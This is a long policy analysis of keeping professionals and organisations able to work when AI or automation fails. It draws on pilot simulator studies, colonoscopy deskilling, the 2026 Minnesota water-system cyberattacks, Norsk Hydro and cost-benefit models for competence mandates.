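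A larger experiment had a similar result. Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues (2014), in *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, put 45 airline pilots into an unannounced stall during an approach to Washington's Reagan National Airport. The researchers had briefed all of them on the recovery procedure, but fewer than a quarter followed it strictly, and fewer than half kept the nose down until the warning stopped. The experiment didn't include an expected version of the same stall for comparison, so it can't show how much of the problem was surprise.

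### Why a rehearsed pass overstates competence

In a real emergency, a pilot has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, choose a response and carry it out. An announced exercise mainly tests the last step. A pilot who knows that an engine is about to fail doesn't have to notice or diagnose the problem, and the Air France 447 crew went wrong at those two steps for most of their fall. Landman told PsyPost that being skilful when surprised is very different from being skilful when not surprised.

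Even a surprise test in a simulator probably overstates how well people would cope in a real emergency. Landman's pilots reported no significantly greater anxiety in the surprise stall than in the expected one, and people in a simulator know their lives are not at risk. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) had 26 pilots do a simple listening task during eight simulated flights. The pilots processed information more slowly when an event had startled them, making them flinch or feel suddenly stressed. Events that were merely unexpected had no significant link to their speed. An examiner who quietly fails an instrument may therefore leave out some of what makes real emergencies hard.

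It is also hard to surprise pilots in a routine check. Landman's team had to invent a fake second experiment to catch pilots off guard, and an airline can't do that every year. Pilots who walk into a simulator for a check know that something will go wrong, even if the examiner hides what and when.

### How many surprises a test needs

Suppose a pilot handles surprises correctly 70% of the time. The pilot has a 70% chance of passing a test with one surprise, and the airline records a pilot who passes as competent. If the test has three independent surprises and the pilot must handle all of them, the chance of passing is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%.

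The stricter test also fails more good pilots. Someone who handles 90% of surprises would pass it only 73% of the time. A longer test with some tolerance for error separates the two pilots better:

| Pilot's success rate on surprises | Passes one of one | Passes three of three | Passes at least eight of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 34% | 38% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 93% |

Ten surprises would take a lot of simulator time, and the pilot would no longer be very surprised by the fourth or fifth. An examiner could spread them over several years of checks, but the pilot's skill may change in the meantime.

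Retakes undo much of the benefit of testing with more surprises. With one retake, the weaker pilot passes the single-surprise test 91% of the time and the three-surprise test 57% of the time. A proficiency check that lets the examiner coach the pilot and repeat the manoeuvre is even more lenient, because the second attempt is no longer a surprise.

All of this assumes that the surprises are independent. If a pilot has one specific weakness, such as never checking the second altimeter, three scenarios that don't involve altimeters will miss it every time, so the variety of scenarios matters as much as their number.

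### Why one doctor's decline can go unseen

A regulator could track results from real work done without AI instead of setting a test. For colonoscopy, the obvious measure is the adenoma detection rate, which fell from 28.4% to 22.4% at the four Polish centres.

To detect a fall of that size reliably takes a surprisingly large number of patients. The standard calculation for comparing two proportions uses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (two-sided) and an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. It gives

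n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.284, p₂ is 0.224 and p̄ is their average, 0.254. The answer is about 825 procedures without AI in each period. The Polish researchers pooled 19 doctors and still had slightly fewer than that.

Those doctors averaged about 42 colonoscopies each in the three months before AI, and about 34 without AI in the three months after. At that pace, one doctor would need nearly five years to establish a baseline and another six to show the decline. With only 100 procedures in each period, the chance of detecting the decline is about 16%.

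Because a regulator only cares about a fall in the rate, it could use a one-sided test, which lowers the number of procedures needed to about 650 in each period. A catastrophic decline, such as a halving of the rate, would show up after about 130 in each period. But a fall of six points, which would matter a great deal to patients, is nearly impossible to detect in one doctor's record. Hospitals can realistically monitor it only for a whole department.

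Much of the noise comes from the patients, most of whom have no growths to find. Testing doctors on recorded colonoscopies known to contain growths would avoid this and could give a usable result in an afternoon. But it would not test how well they move the camera, and it could miss a lapse of attention like the one suspected in Poland.

### Whether recertification predicts performance

The best evidence on retesting people who already hold a certificate comes from American medicine. In 1990 the American Board of Internal Medicine began issuing certificates that expire after ten years, while doctors certified earlier kept theirs for life. Gray and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2014) compared the patients of doctors certified just before and just after the change. The requirement to recertify made no detectable difference to avoidable hospital admissions, although the cost of care grew slightly less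 for patients whose doctors faced it. In the same issue, Hayes and colleagues compared doctors with lifetime and expiring certificates at four veterans' medical centres and found no significant difference on ten measures of primary care.

Exam scores seem more informative than the requirement. In *BMJ Open* in 2021, Gray and colleagues studied visits for symptoms that doctors often misdiagnose. Patients whose doctor had scored in the top third on the recertification exam's diagnostic questions were less likely to die or go into hospital over the next 90 days than patients whose doctor had scored in the bottom third. Several of the researchers worked for the board that runs the exam. Better doctors may also work in better clinics, which could explain some of the difference.

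These findings are compatible because an exam can identify stronger doctors without making anyone stronger, particularly if nearly everyone eventually passes. Doctors may also revise for the exam and forget the material afterwards. A regulator enforcing a competence mandate should therefore look at the scores as well as the number of passes.

The evidence from pilots is consistent with this, since Ebbatson's weaker pilots had all recently passed a proficiency check. None of this research tested whether professionals who pass an exam without AI perform better when their AI fails, which regulators need to know when considering a mandate.

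### Keeping AI out of the examination

A written test can't prove unaided competence if the candidate can ask an AI for the answers. Telling candidates not to use AI isn't enough, since Shen and Tamkin found that some programmers in their study used it anyway.

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a global professional body, decided to restrict remote exams because safeguards could no longer keep up with cheating, especially with AI, its chief executive, Helen Brand, said, according to Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards*. ACCA told students about the change in early November 2025, according to PQ Magazine's *ACCA withdrawal of remote invigilated exams makes the national newspapers!* (2025). From March 2026, candidates must sit its scheduled exams in a centre unless their country has no centre, according to ACCA's *FAQs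 on the limited availability of remote exams*. The law firm Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026) notes that there are also exceptions for medical needs.

Exam halls are less effective at preventing cheating than they used to be. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, wrote to exam boards about wearable devices in November 2026 (*Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments*, 2026). Tes' *Exam boards race to train staff to stop cheating using wearable tech* (2026) reports that the boards now have to train invigilators to deal with these devices before next summer's school exams. An expert in Times Higher Education's *'Checkmate' looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) called a case in New Zealand the tip of the iceberg and warned that banning AI glasses would not solve the problem.

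A university provost argues in Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams 'the worst thing we could do'* (2026) that going back to analogue methods is a poor way to test students' skills. That is reasonable if graduates will always have AI at work, but a competence mandate exists for the times when they won't. Its tests therefore have to exclude AI, even if that makes them unlike an ordinary working day.

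Practical and spoken tests are harder to cheat on. A pilot in a simulator sits near an examiner who controls all the equipment. Some business schools have returned to oral defences, in which students answer questions about their work in person, according to Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026). An examiner can follow up on a vague answer, but can only examine a few people a day. To test people on reading scans, a hospital could provide a workstation with no network connection and ask them to leave their phones and smart glasses outside.

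### Teaching to the test, and the case for random sampling

The standard objection to all such tests is that organisations will teach people to pass them, which is certainly true of predictable tests. Teaching to the test can also entrench a bad standard. Airlines used to teach pilots to recover from a stall by adding power, so as to lose as little altitude as possible. In the newer procedure that Schroeder's team used, pilots lower the nose first. A pilot trained to protect altitude has a reason to hesitate before lowering the nose, the one action that ends the stall.

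Teaching to the test is much less of a problem if the test is a good sample of the job. Suppose a regulator lists 40 tasks and the examiner secretly draws three at random for each candidate. If an airline prepares its pilots for only ten tasks, the chance that all three come from those ten is about 1%. If it prepares them for 30, the chance is still only 41%, so the sensible way to pass is to prepare for all 40.

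The list also has to change, because candidates talk to each other. In an FAA-funded review, *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue that complex aircraft can now get into too many different states for anyone to write a checklist for each. On that view, some of the problems drawn should have no rehearsed answer, which is close to the training in general strategies that Bainbridge wanted.

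Testing without notice also stops people from revising just beforehand. A doctor who knows the date can practise for a fortnight and be rusty again a few months later. Surprise tests of scan reading are fairly cheap. An examiner could give a radiologist a set of archived scans to read for an hour while colleagues cover the work. A hospital that did this twice a year with 50 radiologists would lose 100 hours of their time, or about 12 working days, and would also have to pay for the examiner.

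Surprise tests cost far more for pilots. An airline would have to send a crew that had reported for a flight to a simulator instead, and keep another crew on standby to fly the passengers. It makes more sense to announce the date but hide the content, and to test pilots before any warm-up, as the first look does. Random tasks are also less fair, since one candidate may draw three hard ones. A regulator that suspends people based on their results would need scenarios of similar difficulty, and somebody has to write and try out each one.

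Testing a random sample of staff costs less than testing everyone. If an airline with 2,000 pilots gave 200 of them one surprise each and 70% handled it correctly, the regulator would know the figure for the whole airline to within about six percentage points. That is enough to decide whether the airline's training works, though it would tell the regulator very little about any individual pilot, including the 200 tested. The airline could save the longer and more expensive tests for pilots whose grades are slipping.

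## An organisation's ability to run without automation

Even if every radiologist at a hospital passes a surprise test of reading scans without AI, the hospital may still be unable to read its scans when the AI fails. It may employ too few radiologists for the workload, or the scans may open only in the AI supplier's software. Tests of individual radiologists don't measure the whole hospital's ability to read scans, which patients depend on.

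### What reversion needs besides skill

An organisation needs enough people to do the work when automation fails. After ransomware hit the main server at the water plant in Arkansas City, Kansas, in September 2024, backup systems and manual controls kept the water flowing. But the city had to staff the plant round the clock, pay overtime and bring in retired and outside operators, according to the Cowley Post, a local news site. An employer that has used automation to cut its staff will be short of people as soon as the automation stops.

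Those people need controls that work by hand, and someone has to test the controls periodically, because a valve that nobody has turned for ten years may be stuck. They need instructions that match the present equipment and are available when the network is down. They also need a way to reach each other that doesn't depend on the control system's network, because a utility that runs its phones over that network can lose both at once.

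Someone on duty must also have the authority to switch to manual operation. Disconnecting a system can stop production, so a night-shift worker who needs approval may lose hours finding a manager. Rehearsals reveal such gaps best when the software is off, but the rules for grid-restoration drills don't clearly require turning it off.

### Fallback capacity

Fallback capacity is the amount and quality of service an organisation can deliver after reversion, and for how long. Stating it takes three figures:

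- the service level, meaning the share of normal demand that people can meet to an acceptable standard;
- the time to switch, from the failure until people reach that level;
- endurance, or how long they can keep it up.

Suppose 100 staff at an insurer handle 10,000 claims a day with AI, and each could handle 20 a day without it. Together they could handle 2,000 claims by hand, so the service level is 20% of demand. If half of them are out of practice and work at half speed, the total is

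50 × 20 + 50 × 10 = 1,500

or 15% of demand. This assumes that the slower half make no more mistakes than their colleagues. If their work is too poor to use, the insurer covers only 10%.

Keeping everyone in practice raises the service level by only five percentage points here. The insurer loses the other 80 points because people are much slower than the AI, and it would need 500 well-practised staff to cover all the work. If the AI improved and the insurer cut its staff to 50, the service level would fall to 10% at best, yet all 50 could still pass a skills test, so a regulator who tested only individuals wouldn't detect the drop.

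The time an organisation takes to switch to manual work matters because new work keeps arriving during the switch. Suppose the insurer's AI is out for ten days and manual handling takes the first two to start. Even if all the staff are in practice, 84,000 claims are waiting by the end: 20,000 from the first two days and 8,000 from each of the other eight. If the AI can handle 11,000 claims a day when it returns and 10,000 new ones arrive daily, the backlog shrinks by only 1,000 a day and takes 84 days to clear.

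Staff might manage 30 claims each by working 12-hour days. That would raise the service level to 30%, but they could probably keep it up for only a week or so, not three months.

### Why priorities have to be set in advance

Suppose 1,200 of the 10,000 daily claims are urgent, for example from people whose homes have burned down. Even the out-of-practice workforce could handle 1,500 claims a day, enough to cover every urgent one if staff took those first. If they take claims in the order they arrive, they will handle about 15% of the urgent ones, the same share as of all claims. That is 180 a day, and the other 1,020 join the queue.

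Sorting the claims by hand, at one minute each, would also occupy about 21 people for a full eight-hour day. If those 21 are a typical mix of fast and slow workers, the remaining 79 can handle about 1,185 claims, slightly fewer than the number of urgent ones. If managers give the sorting to 21 of the out-of-practice staff, the rest can handle 1,290, which is just enough, but nobody is likely to work this out on the morning of the failure.

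A better plan is to have customers mark urgent claims on the form, using rules the insurer agreed in advance, so that a simple program or a clerk can find them. Setting the rules early also gives other people a say in who waits. Staff who have to choose during an outage will tend to help whoever complains most.

### The CI Fortify guidance

Two governments now advise operators of critical infrastructure to plan along these lines. Australia's cyber-security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, published *CI Fortify* in October 2025. It asks operators to become able to cut their vital control systems off from the internet and all other networks for three months while maintaining critical services, and to rebuild those systems completely and quickly if attackers damage them.

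The operator has to decide in advance which services are critical, which systems they need and where to disconnect those systems from other networks. It should also set thresholds for when to isolate, which would help with the problem of authority. Isolation will break any automated process that crosses the boundary, and people will most likely have to do that work by hand. For example, if a plant's control system orders chemicals through the office network, someone will have to read the tank levels and phone the supplier. To prepare for rebuilding, operators should keep tested backups offline and spare equipment where staff can reach it.

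The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its own version in May 2026. It advises operators to plan for isolated operation lasting "weeks to months", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site. It also advises them to assume that in a conflict their telecommunications, internet, vendors and service providers will be unreliable, and that attackers will already have some access to their control systems. CISA asks operators to practise replacing systems or moving to manual operation, and to identify critical customers, such as nearby military bases, and the service each can expect.

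CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told reporters that energy utilities and transport systems can choose which customers to supply when capacity falls, but that the water sector isn't designed to work that way. A water utility short of supply mostly has to ask everyone to use less.

Both documents are advisory. The Australian guidance says operators are "encouraged" to reach its goals, and that some may struggle at first because of their networks, business processes or staffing. CISA has begun assessing operators' ability to run in isolation, but only for operators that take part.

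Three months is a demanding standard for endurance, but the guidance is much looser on the rest of fallback capacity. Each operator defines its own critical services, and the Australian text sets no time limit for switching over and doesn't specify how many people should be able to work by hand, or how well. An operator could therefore write a convincing isolation plan without having the staff to carry it out.

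### The attack on Minnesota's water systems

On 26 and 27 July 2026, less than three months after CISA published its guidance, attackers targeted more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota. Most of the confirmed attacks involved equipment that utilities use to monitor and control their systems remotely (Associated Press, *Cyberattacks on Minnesota water systems investigated as officials warn about Iranian hackers*, 2026). US intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible but had not reached a definite conclusion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities*, 2026).

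Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, lost the controls for its well and treatment plant. There was still power, the mayor, Nate George, told MPR News. The city asked residents to limit their water use for a few hours while it supplied them from its water tower.

Accounts differ on how Braham got its water back. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, reports that workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow in a couple of hours. The mayor, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, said that staff isolated the system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes. The difference matters because restoring a backup repairs the automated system and doesn't involve reverting to manual operation. The mayor's account is closer to the source, and it suggests that Braham recovered mainly because it had a good backup and a full water tower.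 The tower usually holds enough drinking water for two days, according to ASIS International, a security industry association.

The plant did revert to manual operation afterwards. The city kept it off the internet, and a week later the city's two public works employees were still running it by hand, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026).

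Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, had a more difficult night. At about 12:30 a.m. on the Monday, 14 lift stations, which pump sewage towards treatment, went offline, and two water towers stopped sending pressure readings. Michael Thompson, the city's public works director, said in CCX Media's *One Week Later* (2026) that the city disconnected its systems and went to "full manual operation". Crews drove to the lift stations and towers to check that they were working. Thompson said sewage could have backed up into basements if nobody had noticed the failure quickly.

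Plymouth's connections were working again by Tuesday afternoon, and water levels and quality were not affected, according to the City of Plymouth's *Communications restored at Plymouth water facilities* (2026). South St. Paul also had to run its water system by hand, according to Carlson's *Cyberattacks highlight risks to Minnesota drinking water systems* (2026). Security Today's *Minnesota Water Facilities Shift to Manual Operations Following Cyberattacks* (2026) also lists St. Cloud as an affected city.

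Staff in Maple Plain used contingency procedures as soon as they found the problem early on Monday (City of Maple Plain, 2026). The council did not meet until four that afternoon, and the mayor then declared an emergency, which made it easier to get outside help. Staff evidently had the authority to switch to contingency procedures without waiting for the council or the mayor.

Residents therefore noticed very little. But most of this evidence comes from the cities, which had reason to reassure people, and the state has not named most of the systems involved. Officials also counted a system as affected if investigators confirmed malicious activity, whether or not it disrupted service. The published accounts do not show how many of the 30 or more systems had to be run by hand, or how many were run badly that way.

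### What federal agencies found later

The best official evidence that manual operation made a difference is in the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a notice published on 30 July about attacks on the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. The FBI found that the harm to each victim depended on the controller, its function and the victim's "capability to switch to manual operations". Some victims lost water pressure or had flooding. The notice supports the case for a manual fallback, but it doesn't compare utilities that could switch with those that couldn't, so it doesn't show how much harm the fallback prevents.

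By late August, CISA had counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers targeted in July, with reports from at least 12 states, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). CISA said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption, but a CISA alert mentions boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations". In some cases attackers had changed passwords to lock operators out. "No significant disruption" seems to mean that no large population went without water, not that utilities coped easily.

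The attacks also exposed a weakness in relying on borrowed staff. Suppliers often set up many customers' networks in similar ways, so attackers may be able to repeat one successful break-in across all of them, as TechInformed explains. Arkansas City could call on outside operators, but a city can't count on that if its neighbours are all running their own plants by hand at the same time.

### Ukraine in 2015 and Norsk Hydro in 2019

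The attack on Ukraine's electricity grid on 23 December 2015 was a harder test of running without automation. Attackers took over the control computers of three regional distribution companies and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers, damaged the devices that linked control rooms to substations, and flooded a call centre with fake calls so that customers couldn't report outages.

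The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and restored power within about six hours. They kept operating with reduced automation for months. The attackers had also tried to block the recovery, but it succeeded because the breakers still had hand controls and the companies still had crews to operate them.

On 19 March 2019, ransomware spread through the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees in 40 countries. The company disconnected its plants, refused to pay the ransom and switched to pen and paper. It had more trouble with information than with machinery. Some retired workers came back to help run production lines the old way.

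How well this worked varied greatly within the company. Its energy business carried on almost normally. The division that makes extruded aluminium products, such as window-frame sections, produced about half its usual output at first and 70–80% after a week, while one unit within it almost stopped. A worker can run a press by hand but needs to know what the customer ordered, and many of those records were on computers that staff could no longer use.

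| Case | Service level | Time to recover service | How long people worked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braham | Normal, with help from the water tower | About 90 minutes, in the mayor's account | At least a week |
| Plymouth | Normal | No interruption to water supply reported | About a day and a half, then extra checks |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Power restored to customers | Up to about six hours | Months, for part of the work |
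| Norsk Hydro, extruded products | About half at first | A week to reach 70–80% | Weeks |

All four kept or restored a much larger share of their service than the insurer in the example could. In the water and electricity cases, this is because machines still delivered the service. Once a person had started a pump or closed a breaker, water or electricity flowed without anyone handling each customer's share, whereas the insurer's staff have to process every claim themselves.

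### Small scale and old equipment

Old equipment helped the attackers get in. According to an explainer from American University, decades-old industrial equipment may not support modern security features, and utilities put off updates to avoid interrupting service. Braham's administrator described some of the city's technology as "dated".

Local control was the feature that helped the towns recover, whatever the equipment's age. Braham's staff can change the amount of chemicals in the water only from inside the plant, so the attackers couldn't alter it remotely. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he had purposely left remote technology out of his own system because securing it would cost too much. Old equipment often has switches and handwheels that people can use, but a utility could also choose to leave remote technology out of a new plant.

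Small scale made manual operation practical. Plymouth's crews had 16 sites to cover. If a visit takes half an hour including the drive, one crew needs eight hours to visit them all, so checking each site every two hours takes four crews. A utility with 400 sites would need 100 crews to do the same. Small scale also had a drawback at Braham, where the plant was small enough for two people to run but there was nobody to replace them if one fell ill.

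Small scale can't be the whole explanation, because Plymouth is not tiny and CISA says attackers targeted utilities of all sizes. The crudeness of the attacks probably helped too, because operators can see when a well has been turned off. The Minnesota towns seem not to have faced falsified pressure readings, which would have left operators unsure which gauges to trust. Their staff had also probably lost less skill than airline pilots or doctors who use AI all day, since people in a department of two have to know the whole plant.

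### A firm run by AI agents

An insurer might use AI agents to read claims, write to customers, negotiate with repair firms and make payments, with ten people supervising. There is little experience of such firms losing their AI, so comparing them with the water utilities is partly guesswork. On the earlier figures, the ten supervisors could handle 200 of the 10,000 daily claims, or 2%, without the AI, however skilled they were.

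Supervisors at a firm run by software agents might be unable to do the work by hand. A pump has a switch that a person can press, but agents can exchange information directly between programs, so the firm may never have built screens for people to use. The supervisors also wouldn't know what the agents had promised each customer, and reading the records of thousands of half-finished conversations would take time. The Norsk Hydro workers who lost their order records had at least dealt with those customers before. A firm that has used agents from the start also has no retired claims handlers to call back.

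It does have a buffer like Braham's water tower, because most claims can wait a few days. A company that used agents to screen payments or dispatch ambulances would not have that buffer.

The city of Braham could restore its controller's program because it had a copy, but a firm that rents an AI model usually has no copy of the model. If the firm were isolated for three months, as in the Australian guidance, it would lose access to a model on a supplier's servers on the first day. The firm could keep an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on its own computers and test it regularly on real claims. Like rebuilding a system with a different AI, this would help if one supplier failed, but not if an attack or a legal order disabled both models.

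The firm could build a fallback, with screens that people can use, a nightly offline list of open claims and more trained staff than it needs on an ordinary day. Competitors without one would have lower costs. To test the fallback, a regulator could have the firm switch off its agents for a day and count how many claims people settled correctly. This would measure the service level and how long the switch takes. It would give little evidence of how long the firm could operate without its agents, which takes a much longer and more expensive exercise to measure.

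## What retained human skill costs under competition

Keeping people able to take over costs money in training time, simulators, spare equipment and slower work. When people practise on real cases that the AI handles better, customers or patients also get worse results. An insurer that keeps its claims handlers in practice pays for this every year and may never need them to take over. A competitor that relies entirely on AI agents has lower costs until the agents fail.

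### Training time and equipment

Some of the best figures on training come from a 2013 US rule that added simulator exercises on stalls, upsets and manual flying for airline pilots. The rule was published with its justification in the FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013), which estimates that the exercises add 30 to 45 minutes to recurrent training and that a simulator rents for $500 an hour, plus the cost of the instructor.

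Simulator rental seems to make up less than a third of the rule's cost. The FAA calculated that the rule would cost $323.1 million over ten years if simulators rented for $550 an hour, and $332.4 million at $600. The extra $50 an hour adds $9.3 million, which implies about 186,000 hours of simulator time. At $500 an hour, those hours would cost $93 million out of a total of roughly $314 million. Most of the rest is probably wages for pilots and instructors.

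Many existing simulators also needed upgrades before they could reproduce the new exercises accurately. The FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards* (2016) puts the cost of these upgrades at $72.7 million. Simulator owners recover this through rental fees, so the rule's cost already includes it.

### Slower work

Doing work more slowly by hand can cost far more than training. In the insurance example, 100 staff each handle 100 claims a day with AI and could handle 20 without it. If people did a tenth of the 10,000 daily claims by hand, those 1,000 claims would take 50 people and the other 9,000 would take 90. The insurer would need 140 staff instead of 100, an increase of 40%.

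The staffing gap widens as the AI improves. If ten people with AI could handle every claim, reserving the same share of claims for manual practice would raise the number needed to 59. Some of the extra money pays for capacity during an outage, though, when 140 staff could handle 28% of demand and 100 could handle only 20%.

In colonoscopy, by contrast, AI makes the inspection about nine seconds longer on average, so working without it takes doctors no extra time but leaves patients worse off.

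### What patients lose without AI, and what they are owed

*Use of artificial intelligence improves colonoscopy performance in adenoma detection* (Makar, Con and colleagues, 2025) pooled 28 randomised trials with 23,861 patients. As summarised in *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 20% in relative terms and cut the adenoma miss rate by 55%.

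*AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* describes an analysis of 44 trials by Soleymanjahi and colleagues, which found that doctors detected adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. At those rates, if a hospital did 1,000 colonoscopies without AI to keep its doctors in practice, they would find adenomas in about 80 fewer patients.

However, most of the extra growths are tiny. ACP Gastroenterology's *AI-assisted colonoscopy does not improve detection of advanced neoplasias* (2024) reports a pooled analysis in which AI did not appear to find more of the advanced growths that matter most. In the 28 trials, doctors using AI also removed harmless growths 39% more often, which is a drawback for patients.

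The benefit also varies between products and hospitals. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pools 48 trials and finds relative gains of 15%, 18% and 26% for the three systems with the firmest evidence. But *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, a trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, found a detection rate of 38.4% with AI and 37.7% without. With only 497 patients analysed, it could have missed a moderate benefit. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) randomised 1,356 people and found a significant gain only among those with a positive stool test, and tiny adenomas accounted for that gain.

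A pessimistic calculation gives a much larger loss. Zhang and colleagues report that each extra percentage point of detection is associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer after a colonoscopy, and that about 1 patient in 1,000 develops such a cancer each year. If the extra growths found with AI were as dangerous as those a better doctor finds, eight extra points would prevent about two cancers per 1,000 patients over ten years. The extra growths are probably less dangerous because so many are tiny, but none of these trials followed patients long enough to count cancers.

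Patients in an AI-free session may get a slightly worse examination so that future patients have a doctor who can cope without the software. Teaching hospitals ask something similar of patients when a trainee treats them. It seems fair for the hospital to tell patients beforehand and let them book a session with AI instead. The hospital should also staff these sessions only with doctors whose unaided detection rate is good, and it could leave the AI on for people with a positive stool test, who may benefit most from it.

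If most patients then choose AI, the hospital will run short of cases for doctors to practise on without it. As a compromise, the hospital could show the AI's output only to a nurse, who would speak up before the doctor moved past a missed growth. This would protect the patient almost as well as ordinary AI assistance, but the doctor would still have AI backup while practising.

### When retaining the skill pays

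Whether all this is worth paying for depends on how likely a failure is and how much harm people could prevent. In yearly terms, retaining the skill pays when

p·r·L > m·N·q + T

On the left, p is the chance of needing the fallback in a given year, L is the loss without it, and r is the share of that loss that skilled people would avoid. On the right, m is the practice share, N is the number of cases a year, q is the quality loss per unaided case, and T is the cost of training. If unaided work is slower, q also includes the extra wages.

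Suppose a hospital group handles 10,000 cases a year and does 10% of them without AI, at a quality loss of $50 each. It also spends $200,000 on training. The yearly cost is

0.1 × 10,000 × $50 + $200,000 = $250,000

If a failure would cost $20 million without a fallback and skilled staff would halve that cost, they save $10 million per failure. The break-even value of p is $250,000 divided by $10 million, or 2.5% a year, which is about one failure in 40 years.

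If the hospital group bears only a fifth of the loss, and patients and other hospitals bear the rest, the group's own saving falls to $2 million and its break-even p rises to 12.5%, or one failure in eight years. At a true risk of 5% a year, the fallback would be worth $500,000 a year to everyone combined but only $100,000 to the group, which pays $250,000 a year for it. A manager who estimated the risk perfectly but looked only at the group's accounts would let the skill lapse, which is why firms left to themselves keep too little of it.

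| Assumptions | Yearly cost | Saving when needed | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $250,000 | $10 million | 2.5% |
| Firm bears a fifth of the loss | $250,000 | $2 million | 12.5% |
| Staff avoid only 10% of the loss | $250,000 | $2 million | 12.5% |
| Quality loss of $1,000 per case | $1.2 million | $10 million | 12% |

The quality loss matters more than it first appears to. At the detection rates from the 44 trials, a loss of $50 per case equals $625 for each patient whose adenoma is missed, which may be about right if nearly all of those adenomas are harmless. Under the pessimistic assumption of two extra cancers per 1,000 patients, at $500,000 each, the loss is $1,000 per case, and the fallback is worth its cost only if failures are about five times as likely as in the original example.

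The share of the loss that people avoid also depends on how much they practise. If keeping a skill requires a minimum share of practice, an organisation below that minimum pays for practice but retains little skill.

The probability of failure is the hardest number to estimate, because few organisations have relied on AI long enough to have a useful record of outages. The condition still helps, because judging whether serious failures are likely to happen more often than once in 40 years is easier than estimating their exact probability.

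### What regulators have calculated

The FAA estimated that its 2013 rule would cost up to $354 million and bring $689 million in benefits, according to AVweb's *FAA Issues Final Pilot Training Rule*. Just over half the expected benefit would therefore cover the highest estimated cost.

To estimate that benefit, the FAA identified 11 accidents between 1988 and 2009 that the training might have prevented or made less severe, and scored how much it would have helped in each. One was the crash of Colgan Air flight 3407 near Buffalo in February 2009, which killed everyone on board and one person on the ground. The captain pulled back on the controls when a stall warning activated. Congress responded in 2010 by ordering the FAA to require stall training.

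Airlines disputed which accidents the FAA should count when estimating the benefits. Southwest argued that no more than four of the accidents behind an earlier version of the proposal involved pilots' actions in flight. Several airlines wanted the FAA to count only the last ten years, because flying had become much safer. When the FAA tried this, the estimated benefits rose by 17%. The shorter period still included the crash of American Airlines flight 587 in 2001, which killed 265 people, so a few terrible accidents probably dominate the estimate, and including or excluding one could raise or lower it considerably.

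The Federal Railroad Administration's *Training, Qualification, and Oversight for Safety-Related Railroad Employees* (2014) requires railroads and their contractors to train workers whose jobs affect safety. The agency estimated that the rule would cost $389.9 million over 20 years, before discounting. The rule covers general safety training and isn't a competence mandate, but it shows what keeping a workforce trained can cost.

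The agency calculated that the rule would pay for itself if it prevented 4.59% of the relevant accidents and incidents, or about 118 a year. Preventing one death and 86 injuries a year would also be enough. The agency believed that better training could reduce accidents, but it had no measured effect, so it did not predict how many the training would prevent. A regulator considering a competence mandate for AI would have much the same problem, and could publish the same kind of break-even figure instead of an estimate of the benefit.

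### How a common rule helps the careful firm

Passengers compare fares but can't see how often an airline's pilots practise stalls. An airline that pays for extra practice therefore gets little credit for it, and competitors that don't can charge less. If every airline has to pay for the practice, an airline that values it no longer loses business to those that would skip it.

The FAA's analysis suggests that airlines had not added this training voluntarily. The agency first assumed that the rule would cost little for airlines in the Advanced Qualification Program, but then found that their programmes lacked most of the new exercises. Competition may not be the only reason, since many simulators could not yet reproduce the exercises well.

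A common rule also gives simulator owners a reason to upgrade. An owner who upgrades voluntarily may find no customers for the improved simulator, but an owner who knows that every airline will need the training can expect to recover the money. The FAA relied on this reasoning when it assumed that a rational owner would choose to upgrade.

The same rule can still cost some firms a larger share of their revenue than it costs others. Of 22 small airlines with enough published data, the FAA expected two to pay more than 1% of their annual revenue. It considered exempting small airlines but decided against it, because they had also had accidents that the training might have prevented.

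Suppliers also compete over training. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the Boeing 737 MAX lists "Level B" training, which does not require a simulator, among the aircraft's design objectives. Boeing had agreed to rebate Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training, according to a statement to a Canadian parliamentary committee recorded by openparliament.ca (2020). At the FAA's price, $1 million would buy 2,000 hours of simulator time.

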